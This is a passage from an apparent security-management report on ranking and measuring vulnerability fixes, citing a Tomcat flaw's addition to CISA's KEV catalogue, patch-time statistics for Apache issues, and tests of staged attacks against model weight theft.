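A flaw's ranking can change abruptly, as it did for CVE-2026-34486 in the web server Apache Tomcat. The flaw has a severity score of 7.5, and a fix had been available since April 2026. CISA added it to the KEV catalogue on 5 August and gave federal agencies until 7 August to install the fix, according to The Hacker News (2026). The attacker behind the n8n attempts had also tried to exploit it manually on nine servers. UT Austin's account of that campaign is dated 3 August, so a team that read such reports could probably have reconsidered the flaw's priority two days before CISA's listing.

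### Measuring success

The number of flaws closed is a poor measure of progress, because a team can raise it by choosing easy ones. The reduction in expected loss per hour of work is a better measure, provided somebody outside the team checks the estimates. The team should also compare the hours it planned with the hours it spent, since an overrun on one task can leave no time for another.

For urgent work, the team should measure the time from the first warning to an effective mitigation, for both typical cases and the slowest ones. Half of Apache's critical issues took no more than 17 days, but a few very slow ones raised the average to 265 days. The team should also compare how much work arrives with how much it finishes. About 94% of the Apache issues joined queues where work arrived at least as fast as people completed it. Better ranking can protect the most important items in such a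 queue from delay, but only more staff or less incoming work will shorten the queue.

A team can also check whether its priority labels affect what people do. Stucke tested how well labels separated quick resolutions from slow ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Apache's labels scored 0.505, Mozilla's 0.643 and those on Red Hat's security updates 0.785. These organisations differ in many ways, so the figures don't show that stricter procedures caused the higher scores. But a team with a score like Apache's would gain little from a more sophisticated formula until people followed its existing labels.

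The team should investigate every incident that involved a weakness it had put off fixing, to find out whether its estimate of the likelihood was unreasonable or an unlikely event happened. Likely attacks soon provide enough cases to correct these estimates, but weight theft is too rare for that. The team has to judge its work against weight theft through staged attacks and recovery exercises, checking, for example, whether a tester could copy the weights and how long staff took to notice.
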